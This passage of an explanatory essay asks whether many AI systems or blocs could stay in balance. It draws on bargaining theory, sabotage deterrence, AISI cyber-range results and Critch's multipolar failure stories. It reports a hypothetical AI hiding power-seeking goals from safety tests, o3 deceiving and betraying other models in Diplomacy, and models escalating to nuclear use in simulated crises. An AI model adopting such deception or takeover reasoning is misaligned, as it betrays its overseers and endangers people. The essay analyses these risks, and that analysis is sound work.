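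Governments could give defensive AIs wider powers in advance, but Barten and Martin warn that such powers could themselves become dangerous, and that voters who don't take the threat seriously are unlikely to approve them. If a defensive AI simply ignored the law, people might turn against it, and the more powerful it was, the more they would fear it. In an extreme case, it would have to seize power itself to keep going. A defensive AI that obeys the law can openly use money, staff, official channels and public trust, which an AI in hiding has to do without.

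Barten and Martin recommend several layers of defence, so that one layer can catch what another misses. In their hypothetical example, a logistics AI passes its safety tests while hiding a wish for more control. Network monitors later detect unusual traffic, and a separate system detects that the AI is using too much computing power. Other AIs help officials put the warnings together, and people disconnect the logistics AI in time.

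How much the layers help depends on whether they fail independently. Three layers that each miss one attack in ten will together let through one in a thousand if their failures are independent. An attacker with 100 attempts then has about a 10% chance of success. If all three layers run on the same AI model and always miss the same attacks, they let through one in ten, and the same attacker is almost certain to succeed.

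Layers of defence also don't help against an attack that avoids them. Barten and Martin call this the "single domain theorem": if attackers can win in even one domain that is sufficient for a takeover, the whole defence fails. This is nearly true by definition, and which domains are sufficient remains an open question. They rate biology as currently strongly favouring attackers and computer security as moderately favouring them, but they call these ratings speculative and used AI to help write the analysis. Seth Herd, a commenter on the analysis, thought that such defences might hold for months or years against AIs of roughly human ability but would not hold against AIs that can plan and invent at a truly superhuman level.

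### Tests on simulated networks

The British institute AISI has tested how well AI models can attack computer networks built for the purpose. One of these, The Last Ones, simulates a company's network. Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Two years earlier, the best models could barely manage beginners' exercises.

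Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish the simulation, in two of ten attempts. Each model had only ten attempts, so the difference between their results means little. Neither had yet completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system. By May, Mythos Preview had completed both in later tests, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

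A success rate of 30% is high for an attacker that can choose among many targets, because it would have a 97% chance of taking over at least one of ten similar networks. But the simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones. AISI says they had no active defenders and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended networks once it has access to them.

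Active defenders could make a large difference, because a long attack gives them many chances to notice it and they need to catch it only once. If they had a 5% chance of catching the attacker at each of the 32 steps, they would catch it before the end about 81% of the time. The model's success rate would fall from 30% to about 6%, and its chance of taking over at least one of ten networks would fall from 97% to about 45%. However, a more careful AI might take fewer visible steps, and a faster one might finish before anybody responded.

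### Whether a few months are enough

Developers can give defenders a head start by letting them use a strong new model before anyone else. The head start lasts until attackers get a similar model. In 2026, open-weight models were roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. In that time, defenders have to find the flaws, write fixes and get people to install them. AI can speed up the first two steps, but installation often has to wait until the owner can switch the machine off.

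The next table shows what share of machines would still have a flaw if a constant fraction of the remaining ones installed the repair each month:

| Machines repaired each month | Unrepaired after 1 month | After 4 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.01% | almost none |
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 2% |
| 10% | 90% | 66% | 53% |

A few months could be plenty of time to patch phones and web browsers that update themselves, but not factory equipment or hospital devices that their owners update once a year. A power grid may depend on such machines. A published patch can also show attackers where the flaw was, so owners who are slow to update may be in more danger after a patch comes out than before. Buterin's proposal to make owners liable when an AI takes over their equipment would give them a reason to update sooner.

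A head start helps defenders only against attackers who are behind. If the misaligned AI is itself the most capable model, it can look for flaws first and keep the best ones secret. Kokotajlo fears that aligned AIs six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would lose. He would feel better if several companies were within three months of the leader, but he expects making an AI safe to delay a company by longer than that. Davidson thought a six-month gap was acceptable, because both a takeover and the defences against it would require years of physical construction. His argument is stronger for robots and factories than for hacking, where an attacker can use a flaw on the day it finds it.

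### Why disease is harder to defend against

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio disputes the argument that good AIs would win because there are more good people. He replies that a well-meaning owner doesn't guarantee a well-behaved AI, and that a majority of good AIs might still lose to a few rogue ones, because the rogues can strike first and choose a form of attack that is hard to stop. He considers biological weapons a prime candidate. An attacker can prepare them quietly, and the disease keeps spreading while defenders look for a cure.

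Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* offers the most detailed case for the defence. He estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, rapid testing by three, and a modest boost to people's immune systems by 1.5. Together these would cut it 18-fold. He gives a range of 10 to 20 and says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Epidemiologists usually estimate that a person with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. A tenfold cut would leave 1.2 to 1.8, so the outbreak would still grow. His claim holds only near the top of his range, or where many people are already immune.

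It also requires nearly everyone to have the protection. Suppose the measures cut transmission by a factor of 18 wherever people use them and do nothing elsewhere. In a simple model where people mix evenly, the share of transmission that they must cover depends on how infectious the disease is:

| People each case infects without protection | Coverage needed to stop growth |
|---|---|
| 2 | 53% |
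| 3 | 71% |
| 5 | 85% |
| 15 | 99% |

This resembles Garfinkel and Dafoe's second condition, that the defender can cover every point. They named attacks with pathogens as a case for later study and did not say whether the condition holds there. Covering nearly all the places where people share air would be a huge building project. Unlike a software patch, an air filter protects only the room it is in.

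Speed matters more than in most conflicts because infections multiply. If cases double every five days, they grow less than threefold before a response that takes one week to deploy, but more than 16,000-fold before one that takes ten weeks. Filters that are already running work without this delay, whereas people have to identify a disease before they can design, produce and administer a vaccine. Buterin's hopes for biology therefore rest largely on what people install before an attack. In *d/acc*, he imagines a city in 2042 that stops an outbreak within two months, after spending years installing air filters and handing out pocket testers.

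He argues that an AI already in a powerful position would not risk that position on a biological attack that might partly fail, because the survivors would fight back. He does not claim that people would come through such a war unharmed. The prospect of retaliation could deter an AI that is doing well and has time, but it would do less to deter one that expects its developers to shut it down next week. Barten and Martin think that such an AI might gamble on a small chance of success.

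According to Bengio, armies have rarely used biological weapons, mainly because a disease can infect the people who released it and may mutate to escape any cure they have prepared. Those risks would not deter an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. But the misaligned AI in the 99-to-1 scenario has shareholders, executives and a government on its side, and the disease could infect them too. It would have to hide the plan from them or convince them that it could keep them safe. If it lacked capable robots, it would also be killing workers it still needed.

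## Whether many independent AI systems would stay in balance

If no bloc can destroy the others with a single attack, several may survive side by side. The hope for balance requires this to last. The political scientists Ordeshook, Niou and Rose distinguish two kinds of stability. An international system is stable when no state is in danger of losing its sovereignty, which for AI blocs means that none is eliminated. Its resources are stable when the distribution of wealth and power changes only because some economies grow faster than others, which for AI blocs means that none takes anything from another. Ten blocs could have the first kind of stability without the second if they all survived for decades while continually forcing one another to hand over data centres.

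### Three blocs that cannot trust each other

In *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1986) assumed that leaders want as many resources as possible but also want their countries to survive. In their model, the desire to survive restrains the desire for resources.

Suppose bloc A holds 120 units of resources, B holds 100 and C holds 80. Any coalition with more than half of the 300 units can defeat the rest and take what they have. No bloc can do this alone, but any two can together. A and B might therefore agree to destroy C and divide its 80 units. But if A came out of the war with more than 150 units, it could destroy B next. B will only agree to a plan that gives A at most 30 of C's units, so the most A can get is 150.

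C can save itself by giving A those 30 units straight away. This gives A as much as it could have gained from the war, without fighting. B and C together then hold exactly half of the resources, so they can't defeat A. A would only join B against C for a gain, but any gain would give A the majority it needs to destroy B, so B would refuse. Nobody has a reason to attack, and C survives with 50 units.

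| Threatened bloc | Cheapest concession that gives another bloc half | Result |
|---|---|---|
| C | 30 units to A | A 150, B 100, C 50 |
| B | 30 units to A | A 150, B 70, C 80 |
| A | 50 units to B | A 70, B 150, C 80 |

The system is stable in the sense that all three blocs survive in every case, but their resources can change. The leader has to give up the most when the other two combine against it.

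Distrust can protect the blocs even without concessions. If A and B destroyed C and kept only what they started with, A would still be stronger than B and could turn on it. B can foresee this and stay out. The same reasoning can make a very weak bloc valuable to others. If four blocs had 20, 11, 7 and 3 units, the three smaller ones could defeat the largest by 21 to 20. But the bloc with 11 would then be stronger than the other two combined, so those two would refuse to join. Without the bloc with 3 units, the largest would have more than half of the total, so the middle two have a strong interest in preserving the smallest.

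A small bloc is vulnerable when no coalition needs its resources to win. If four blocs hold 120, 100, 75 and 5 units, the three largest can divide the smallest bloc's 5 units without weakening their own positions much. Similarly, in a world with a few giant AI companies and many small open-source projects, the companies could remain in balance with one another while eliminating the projects.

These results depend on each bloc fearing its partners. If any two blocs could trust each other completely, and a war would destroy a tenth of the 300 units, the two winners would share 270. A peace settlement would have to give every pair at least 270 to keep it from attacking, so the three pairs' totals would have to add up to at least 810. But each bloc belongs to two pairs, so those totals can only add up to 600. Some pair will always do better by fighting, unless war destroys at least a third of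 everything. Gallop (2016) similarly concluded that when a dispute involves more than two states, their preferences are sometimes so far apart that no agreement will keep all of them from fighting.

This reason to expect balance is weaker if advanced AIs are good at keeping pacts. C was protected by B's fear of A. If Yudkowsky is right that AIs could verify one another's intentions by reading code, B would no longer have to fear A, and the two could safely gang up on C.

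The model also assumes that everyone knows exactly how strong everyone else is, that resources can be divided as finely as the blocs like, and that the larger side always wins. Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, compared their idealized world to the frictionless planes of introductory physics and claimed only that a balance of power keeps every state sovereign in at least one such world. The model would not cover an AI that doesn't mind being destroyed, like the reckless gambler in Christiano's list.

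Evidence from real states is mixed. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell, 1996) found that statistical studies had supported both sides of a long dispute over whether an even distribution of power is safer than a lopsided one. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* argues from ancient Mediterranean and East Asian cases that systems with three great powers are more warlike than systems with two or with many. The two weaker powers usually ally against the strongest, as balance-of-power theory predicts. But when one power suddenly declines, the other two have a strong incentive to race each other to prey on it. An AI bloc could decline overnight if it discovered a fault in its main model and had to switch it off, so taking that precaution might expose it to attack by its rivals.

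### When one bloc grows faster

Now let the three blocs grow. Suppose A's resources double every four months while those of B and C double every six. After a year, A has eight times what it started with and the others have four times:

| | A | B | C | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 120 | 100 | 80 | 40% |
| After one year | 960 | 400 | 320 | 57% |
| After two years | 7,680 | 1,600 | 1,280 | 73% |

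A holds more than half of the resources after about seven months. From then on it can defeat B and C even if they fight together, so the balance ends, although B and C are both far richer than before. The concession that saved C would make things worse, because it leaves A with exactly half, and any further growth advantage would immediately give A a majority.

B and C might therefore decide to fight while they still have 60% of the resources. A can foresee this and might try to hide its growth or attack one of them first.

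The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, argued that differences in growth could produce a singleton. If AI speeds up AI research, a project slightly ahead of its competitors may pull away from them before they can respond. The same lead in months can be trivial or overwhelming, depending on how fast the technology is moving. Four months is roughly how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones:

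| Time in which AI capability doubles | Advantage from a four-month lead |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 1.6 times |
| 4 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |

Bostrom also considered why countries with a large lead have not always used it. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and did not conquer the world. He thought much of this restraint came from human traits, such as aversion to risk, moral scruples and the difficulty of getting large organisations to act together. An AI with a simple goal and many obedient copies might lack these traits.

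The usual reply is that rivals tend to catch up with a leader. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that progress in AI, like progress elsewhere, comes from many modest improvements in many places, which competitors copy, buy or work out for themselves. Staff change jobs, spies steal model weights, and a company that sells access to its best model also lets rivals study its answers. A leader that refused to trade would lose the benefit of others' discoveries.

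Imitation can preserve a balance only if it is quick. In the three-bloc example, A gains one doubling a year on its rivals, or a twelfth of a doubling each month. Suppose that advantage comes entirely from software, and B and C close a fifth of the gap each month. The gap then settles at a third of a doubling, and A's share levels off at about 46%. If they close only a tenth of the gap each month, A still gets its majority after about 15 months.

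It also has to apply to whatever makes the leader strong. A rival can copy a training method in weeks but needs years to build a chip factory. The best models have stayed close in capability, as LeCun predicted, while ownership of the hardware has become more concentrated. If conflicts depend mainly on how many AIs each side can run, the concentration of hardware matters more than the similarity of the models.

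### Why blocs might fight when a deal would suit them both

A bloc that expects to lose ground could offer the leader a settlement instead of fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments ever go to war, since war destroys part of what they are fighting over. They could instead agree on the probable result in advance and share what they save. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applied Fearon's answer to a conflict between people and AIs of roughly human ability. Much of his analysis also applies to conflicts between AI blocs.

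Let p be one side's chance of winning and d the part of the total that a war would destroy. That side expects p × (1 − d) from a war, and its opponent expects (1 − p) × (1 − d). A settlement that gives the first side a share x is better for both whenever

p × (1 − d) < x < 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − d).

If the sides are equally strong and a war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, each expects 40% from fighting, so any split between 40–60 and 60–40 is better for both. The width of this range always equals the share the war would destroy. A war fought mostly by software might destroy very little, which would leave only a narrow range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting.

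Disagreement about strength can rule out any settlement, because each side judges an offer by its own estimate of its chances of winning. If a war would destroy 20% of the disputed resources, a settlement both sides would accept exists only if their estimates add up to no more than 125%. Two blocs that each think they have a 60% chance can still make peace, but not if each thinks it has a 70% chance. If a war would destroy only 2%, the limit falls to about 102%, so even slight overconfidence on both sides leads to war.

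Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely an AI is to win a war, and there has never been a war of this kind to learn from. An AI may also behave differently in situations unlike its training, and both sides have reasons to bluff. He adds that people may be slow to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent, and would then see nothing to negotiate.

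Some of these difficulties would be smaller between AI blocs. Goldstein points out that nobody knows how well attacks designed for people would work on machines, but two AI blocs would have similar hardware and weaknesses. If they had trained on much the same data, they might also draw similar conclusions from the same evidence. They would still have hidden abilities, however. A bloc can't prove that it can exploit a secret flaw in its opponent's software without giving the opponent a chance to fix it.

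#### Promises that expire

Growth remains a problem even with perfect information. Suppose again that there are three blocs, that each side's chance of winning equals its share of resources, that a war destroys 20% of all resources, and that B and C fight together. If B and C fight now, they expect 60% × 80% = 48% of everything from then on. If they wait a year, their combined share falls to 43%, and A can offer them as little as 43% × 80%, or about 34%, because they would expect no more from fighting then.

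A could try to compensate them during the coming year. But if that year makes up 5% of the value of the whole future, giving them everything for the year would raise their total only to about 38%, and they would still do better by fighting now. A should be willing to promise them half of everything permanently, since it expects only 32% from an immediate war, but in a year's time nobody could make A keep the promise.

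Goldstein argues that a power shift can lead a state to act before a rival grows stronger, as Israel did when it attacked an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. He thinks AI makes such shifts more likely because larger training runs produce better models, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AIs may help improve themselves. He cites Fearon's argument that states can often bargain their way through a gradual shift. Sudden jumps are more dangerous because the weaker side has no time to adjust the terms.

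The concession itself may shift power. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1997) studied disputes over things such as territory, which make their owner stronger in the next dispute. Advanced chips are an extreme case. A bloc that gives up a tenth of its computing power in exchange for peace will have less to bargain with next year, when its rival may ask for more. Goldstein gives two further examples that would be hard to split. One is whether an AI may improve itself, since even a limited right to do so would give it somewhat more power. The other is whether it must accept an off switch.

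*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) asks why a rising state doesn't reassure its rivals by limiting its own future strength. States do limit themselves fairly often, for example by setting up demilitarised zones or abandoning weapons programmes. A leading AI bloc could accept a cap on its training runs, or put its chips under a lock like the one Buterin proposed and let its rivals sign the weekly permits. Rivals can inspect a large data centre more easily than they can check for a new algorithm, so a cap would work best while progress still depends on hardware.

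#### Keeping a war small

If fighting starts, the blocs may still want to limit it. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side chooses total or limited war. If both choose limited war, they get 0.4 each, and if both choose total war, they get 0.1 each. If they choose differently, the side waging total war gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Limited war is best for a side that is at least 50% confident that its opponent will choose it too, but total war is safer if the side is less confident than that.

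Human armies build this confidence with boundaries that both sides recognise, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. Goldstein fears that people and AIs would share few such boundaries, because AIs may have no civilians or cities that people could spare in return for AIs sparing theirs. Two mixed blocs could agree on boundaries more easily, since both include people and depend on power stations. They might agree to leave hospitals alone, or publish what Leo Szilard in 1955 called price lists, stating in advance what an attacker would lose for each attack. But many data centres are in or near cities, so even a bloc that chose its targets carefully would endanger people by attacking its opponent's computers.

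### Inspection and merger

Advanced AIs might solve some of these problems better than governments do. Weapons inspectors can't examine a president's intentions, but an AI's intentions are somewhere in its weights, which another AI could in principle read. Two blocs could also bring their estimates of p closer together without fighting a real war, by running thousands of simulated ones with a shared program. For much the same reason, Goldstein recommends better measurement, more research on how AI systems work inside, and realistic war games.

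However, reading the weights wouldn't be enough, because a rival might have other models hidden elsewhere. Proving that it has no secret data centres is much harder than proving that a data centre exists.

Preventing war also conflicts with preventing collusion. Goldstein suggests designing AIs to analyse information as people do, so that people and AIs will make similar estimates of who would win a war. In the same paper, he suggests varying the designs of AIs so that they will struggle to organise against people, and Drexler wanted variety for the same reason. AIs that think alike will agree more easily about who would win a war, but also about whose resources to take.

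Merging goals would solve the problem of expiring promises most completely. In the growth example, A expects 32% from an immediate war, and B and C together expect 48%. All three should therefore prefer to war a joint successor that gives A's goals any weight between 32% and 52%. Once the successor controls everything, A's faster growth no longer threatens B and C, because A no longer exists separately. The obstacles to the joint successor that Ruthenis described would apply here too.

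A successful merger would also end the balance, because the three blocs would become a singleton with a compromise goal. If the main attraction of having many AIs is that none of them rules, the merger would remove that attraction. AIs seem less likely to remain independent as they become better at making binding agreements.

### Watchers that watch each other

Other proposals try to keep the peace without merging anyone. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, start from the idea that civilisation is already a superintelligence, one that combines people and machines, knows far more than any individual and grows more capable every year, but has no single goal. Insofar as people deal with each other voluntarily, it tends to move towards outcomes that benefit some without harming others. The three writers think society would do better to strengthen this process than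 to replace it with an AI designed to hold the right values, partly because nobody is likely to adopt the replacement.

Their plan for preventing attacks relies on monitoring, which they divide into three kinds. A government can watch everyone, which tends to lead to abuse. Everyone can watch everyone, including the government, which limits abuse but destroys privacy. A network of automatic agents can also do the watching and reveal nothing to any person unless it detects something everyone agreed on beforehand. They prefer the automatic network but admit it would be hard to build. William Binney, an American intelligence official, started a similar programme called Thinthread, which encrypted data about individuals until a judge found good reason to unlock it. His agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of September 2001.

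For advanced nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, the watchers would also have the power to act. They would monitor one another and immediately disable any that malfunctioned. To earn public trust, the designs would be open, and all parties would switch the system on at the same moment. Peterson and colleagues call the aim "mutually assured survival", in contrast to the mutually assured destruction of the nuclear age.

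This would address several weaknesses of an ordinary balance. Blocs that could see each other's preparations would be less likely to overestimate their chances of winning, and switching on together would remove the advantage of going first. Rules that apply from the start would also be harder to break than promises made later. But Peterson and colleagues say the network would effectively hold a monopoly on force. Its parts might belong to different owners, but in matters of war it would act as a singleton. If all the watchers ran the same open-source program, a flaw in it could also turn them all off at once.

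They treat secure computers as a precondition for everything else. They say most of the techniques for building them have existed since the 1960s and 1970s, but the world's software rests on older foundations that would cost trillions of dollars to replace. They hope that secure systems can develop alongside the old ones and gradually replace them, as personal computers did with mainframes. They don't expect a disaster to speed this up, because frightened organisations tend to spend more on the methods they already know.

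#### The balances that failed

One weakness of the argument from civilisation's record is that we notice the balances that have survived. Suppose 1,000 systems of rival states each had a 50% chance of collapsing into an empire in any century. After 300 years, about 875 would have come under the rule of one power and about 125 would still be balanced. Historians living in one of those 125 might conclude that rivalry is naturally stable.

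Many balances of power between states have ended with one state dominating the others. China's Warring States formed and broke alliances for over two centuries until Qin finished conquering its rivals in 221 BC. Rome absorbed the kingdoms that had balanced each other around the eastern Mediterranean. In 2007 William Wohlforth and colleagues published case studies of eight international systems outside modern Europe, covering more than 2,000 years. They found that balance and domination by one power were both common, which contradicts any theory that international systems naturally tend towards balance.

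Defenders can reply that the survivors may have shared something that AI blocs could copy. Europe's states, for example, were separated by mountains and seas, and armies usually get weaker the further they travel. Goldstein notes that conflicts with AI may lack this protection, because an attack over a network loses little strength with distance. Empires also broke up eventually, which gave rivals another chance, but an AI with copies of itself everywhere might never face the disputed successions and distant rebellions that ended many of them.

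### Deterrence by sabotage

States that can't watch each other perfectly might still be able to stop a rival from pulling ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state racing towards superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. It could lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and use the system to dominate its rivals. The rivals therefore have strong reason to interfere, first by secretly corrupting training runs and in the extreme by bombing data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that the major powers are already close to this situation. To make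 it safer, they want states to communicate clearly which steps would provoke which response, make their data centres more transparent and build them far from cities. They also want states to keep AI chips and model weights away from terrorists and to invest in their own AI and chip industries.

In the growth example, B and C could use sabotage to slow A's relative growth. A's resources double relative to its rivals' each year, so an attack that destroyed half of them would cancel a year's relative growth. An attack that destroyed a tenth would cancel less than two months' worth. B and C would have to keep repeating such small attacks, and A would probably get better at stopping them or start to retaliate.

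If the threat of sabotage is strong enough to deter a bid for dominance, rivals never have to carry it out. Suppose a government values a successful bid at 100, the existing balance at 40, and a sabotaged bid at 20. It will hold back only if it thinks the chance of sabotage is above 75%. Rivals with an 80% chance of noticing the project and an 80% chance of then disabling it would stop it only 64% of the time, so the government would go ahead.

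Critics doubt that rivals would notice in time. Unlike a nuclear explosion, a training run that leads to superintelligence may look no different from other training runs. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has argued that intelligence agencies could miss a breakthrough in algorithms that needs few additional chips, and could also see a breakthrough where there is none. False alarms would lead to attacks on harmless projects.

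Other critics question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr point out that nuclear powers threaten to respond to an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would strike first to stop a rival from becoming too strong. That is closer to the Israeli raid on Iraq, except that the target might have nuclear weapons. A government might also hesitate to start a war over a system that might prove to be a useful but ordinary product. And if it did attack, copies of the model's weights could survive elsewhere.

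Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that the alternatives aren't reassuring either. Katzke and Futerman's argument that rivals would have reason to attack a racing state also supports MAIM, because if rivals would attack anyway, it is better that they say so in advance. The proposal seems most useful for gaining time while large data centres remain necessary and visible. It works less well against companies or AI systems that can spread their work over many ordinary machines, or against an AI like the misaligned one in the 99-to-1 scenario, which did nothing that looked like a bid for dominance until it was already rich.

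### What language models do in strategic games

No AI blocs have yet had to maintain a balance of power, but researchers have watched language models play games that require similar decisions. In Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War, seven powers compete for 34 supply centres, and the first to hold 18 wins. The players negotiate before each turn and then all move at once, and nothing forces them to keep their word. As in Niou and Ordeshook's model, a player wins with just over half of the resources, so the others need to stop the leader before it reaches that point.

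In June 2025 Alex Duffy, of the media company Every, described about 15 games, each played by seven language models from a pool of 18. OpenAI's o3 was the most successful, largely because it deceived its opponents, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only other model to win a game. In one match, Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to victory when o3 secretly organised a coalition against it. It recruited Gemini's ally, Claude Opus 4, by promising a four-way draw, which the rules didn't allow. After the coalition stopped Gemini, o3 betrayed Claude, eliminated it and won.

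The players combined against the leader, as balance-of-power theory predicts, but this only changed who won. Claude helped a partner that could become strong enough to destroy it, a mistake that B avoids in the three-bloc model. This was only one match, and its rules required a winner, which made a lasting balance impossible. The models might have kept their agreements longer if they could have earned something from a draw.

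Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, published a larger set of simulated crises in early 2026. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, each model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced.

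At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model surrendered or made a real concession, however badly it was losing. Claude generally did what it announced while the stakes were low, which made its signals believable, but went further than it announced once the crisis became serious. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a time limit and lost them. When it knew a deadline was approaching, it escalated sharply and won most of those games.

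GPT-5.2's change of behaviour resembles Goldstein's account of power shifts, in which a side that expects to lose later has a reason to fight now. Each game had only two players, so Payne's simulations can't show whether a third would have joined the weaker side. The models also had nothing real to lose, and a model trained on many stories about nuclear crises may escalate because that is what usually happens in them. Newer models have since replaced all three. Still, nothing in the games suggests that language models trust each other's promises more easily than governments do, and the model that was most honest at first later used its reputation to surprise its opponents.

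## What a balance among AIs would leave for humans

A balance of power can preserve every bloc without protecting the people who live in them. Blocs run by AIs might kill people while fighting one another, or hand more and more decisions to AI to keep up with their rivals until people have no influence left. The AIs might also settle their differences on terms that give people nothing. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes all three in stories. Humanity dies out in each story, though no single person, company or AI is the cause.

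### Wars by mistake

In Critch's story Flash War, two countries build AI systems to monitor each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. A system malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening. In one version, the system retaliates automatically. In the other, officials make the decision, but they have public orders to retaliate and the system misinforms them. Everyone dies in both versions. More reliable detectors would make this less likely, but Critch thinks deterring threats with threats is also part of the cause.

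Adding blocs makes a balance harder for any one of them to overturn, but it could also make such accidents more likely, because more systems can fail. Suppose each bloc's system has an independent 1% chance every year of raising a false alarm that starts a war. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one war is 45% with two blocs, 60% with three and 95% with ten.

Carl Shulman, a researcher commenting on Critch's post, doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand such decisions to systems so bad at foreseeing disaster. He argued that an AI good enough to be trusted with nuclear weapons should be able to warn its owners about this risk. Another participant replied that leaders might see an AI outperform people at many other tasks and wrongly assume it could also handle a crisis well. The language models in Payne's simulated crises used nuclear weapons in nearly every game, which gives this reply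 some support, although those models are much weaker than the systems Shulman had in mind.

### Competition that pushes people out

Critch's main story, the Production Web, begins with software that recommends business decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work, and companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated companies in construction, materials and power supply close deals faster, so they trade more and more with one another, until as a group they need nothing from other companies. They replace their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages, and sell people plenty of cheap goods.

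Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and their low prices make it hard to prove in court that the companies harm consumers. People eventually realise that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival. By then the companies supply too many basic needs, and defend their sites too well, for anyone to stop them. They keep using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, until nobody can survive.

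Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with governments demanding detailed reports from the companies. In that second version, countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. The story ends the same way each time. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues whichever people, companies or machines carry out each step. For example, if one person wanders off from a group walking to a restaurant, the others keep going and that person soon catches up. Repairing or shutting down a single AI might change just as little, so Critch also wants people to reduce the competition itself.

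How strong the pressure is depends on how much human control slows a company down. Suppose ten companies start with equal shares of a market and nine of them grow by 10% a year. The tenth grows more slowly because people review its decisions:

| Growth with human review | Market share after 20 years |
|---|---|
| 9.9% | 9.8% |
| 8% | 7% |
| 5% | 4% |

A company could afford the first of these for a very long time, while the last would probably cost its managers their jobs.

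Another of Critch's stories ends in a stable balance among AIs. Automated organisations make deals very quickly, win public favour with free houses, and persuade governments to give up their nuclear weapons. Three of them then begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. To avoid conflict, they divide the planet and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors, and each fortifies its own. The peace holds, but people lose the land, water and air they need because they had no part in the agreement.

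### Whether aligned AIs would prevent it

Christiano objected that these stories describe ordinary misalignment. He argued that if a company's AI really serves its shareholders and they are running out of oxygen, the AI should work as hard to secure oxygen as it does to build factories. He also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to the board what was happening.

Critch answered that the board would have told its automated chief executive to check in less often, because the meetings slowed the company down. Every board would want the others to stop reducing check-ins, but none would manage to bring that about. Christiano replied that an AI that keeps its owners content from day to day while drifting from what they want is a central example of misalignment.

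Christiano is right about the label, but Critch's prediction is about which systems companies will accept. He expects them to deploy an AI once it is reliable enough to give them an advantage over competitors. That is a lower standard than being reliable enough to keep people alive once every company uses one. Christiano thought meeting the higher standard would take very few extra resources once developers knew how to align an AI at all. Critch thought small advantages could add up without ever being large enough to alarm a regulator.

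Shulman gave the strongest reason to expect people to coordinate. A handful of governments control most of the relevant industry and have legal and physical power over the companies in it. They have gone to war over much less than human extinction, and have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers didn't lie to them, these governments would learn that unrestrained competition would kill everyone, including them. They could then slow down together and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. Shulman allowed that this might change if AI let small companies or countries match the great powers. He also thought the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with good advice, but considered this unlikely.

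### Losing influence gradually

Leaders have less reason to act if the danger is that ordinary citizens will slowly stop mattering. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without any AI seeking power, and even if each one did what its user asked. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states shape people's lives, and they broadly produce what people want.
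2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AIs may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
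5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company can use its wealth to change laws, for instance, and then use the new laws to become wealthier.
6. If all the systems drift away from what people want, people could lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, and eventually even to feed themselves.

The second step matters most. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Companies therefore have to produce what people want, and people have money to spend mainly because companies need their work. Governments also need people to pay taxes and to staff the police, the army and the civil service. Even a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse an order or join a revolt. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less, and Kulveit and colleagues expect a state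 funded by taxes on AI companies to behave similarly. If its security forces were automated, a government would also no longer have to worry about soldiers disobeying.

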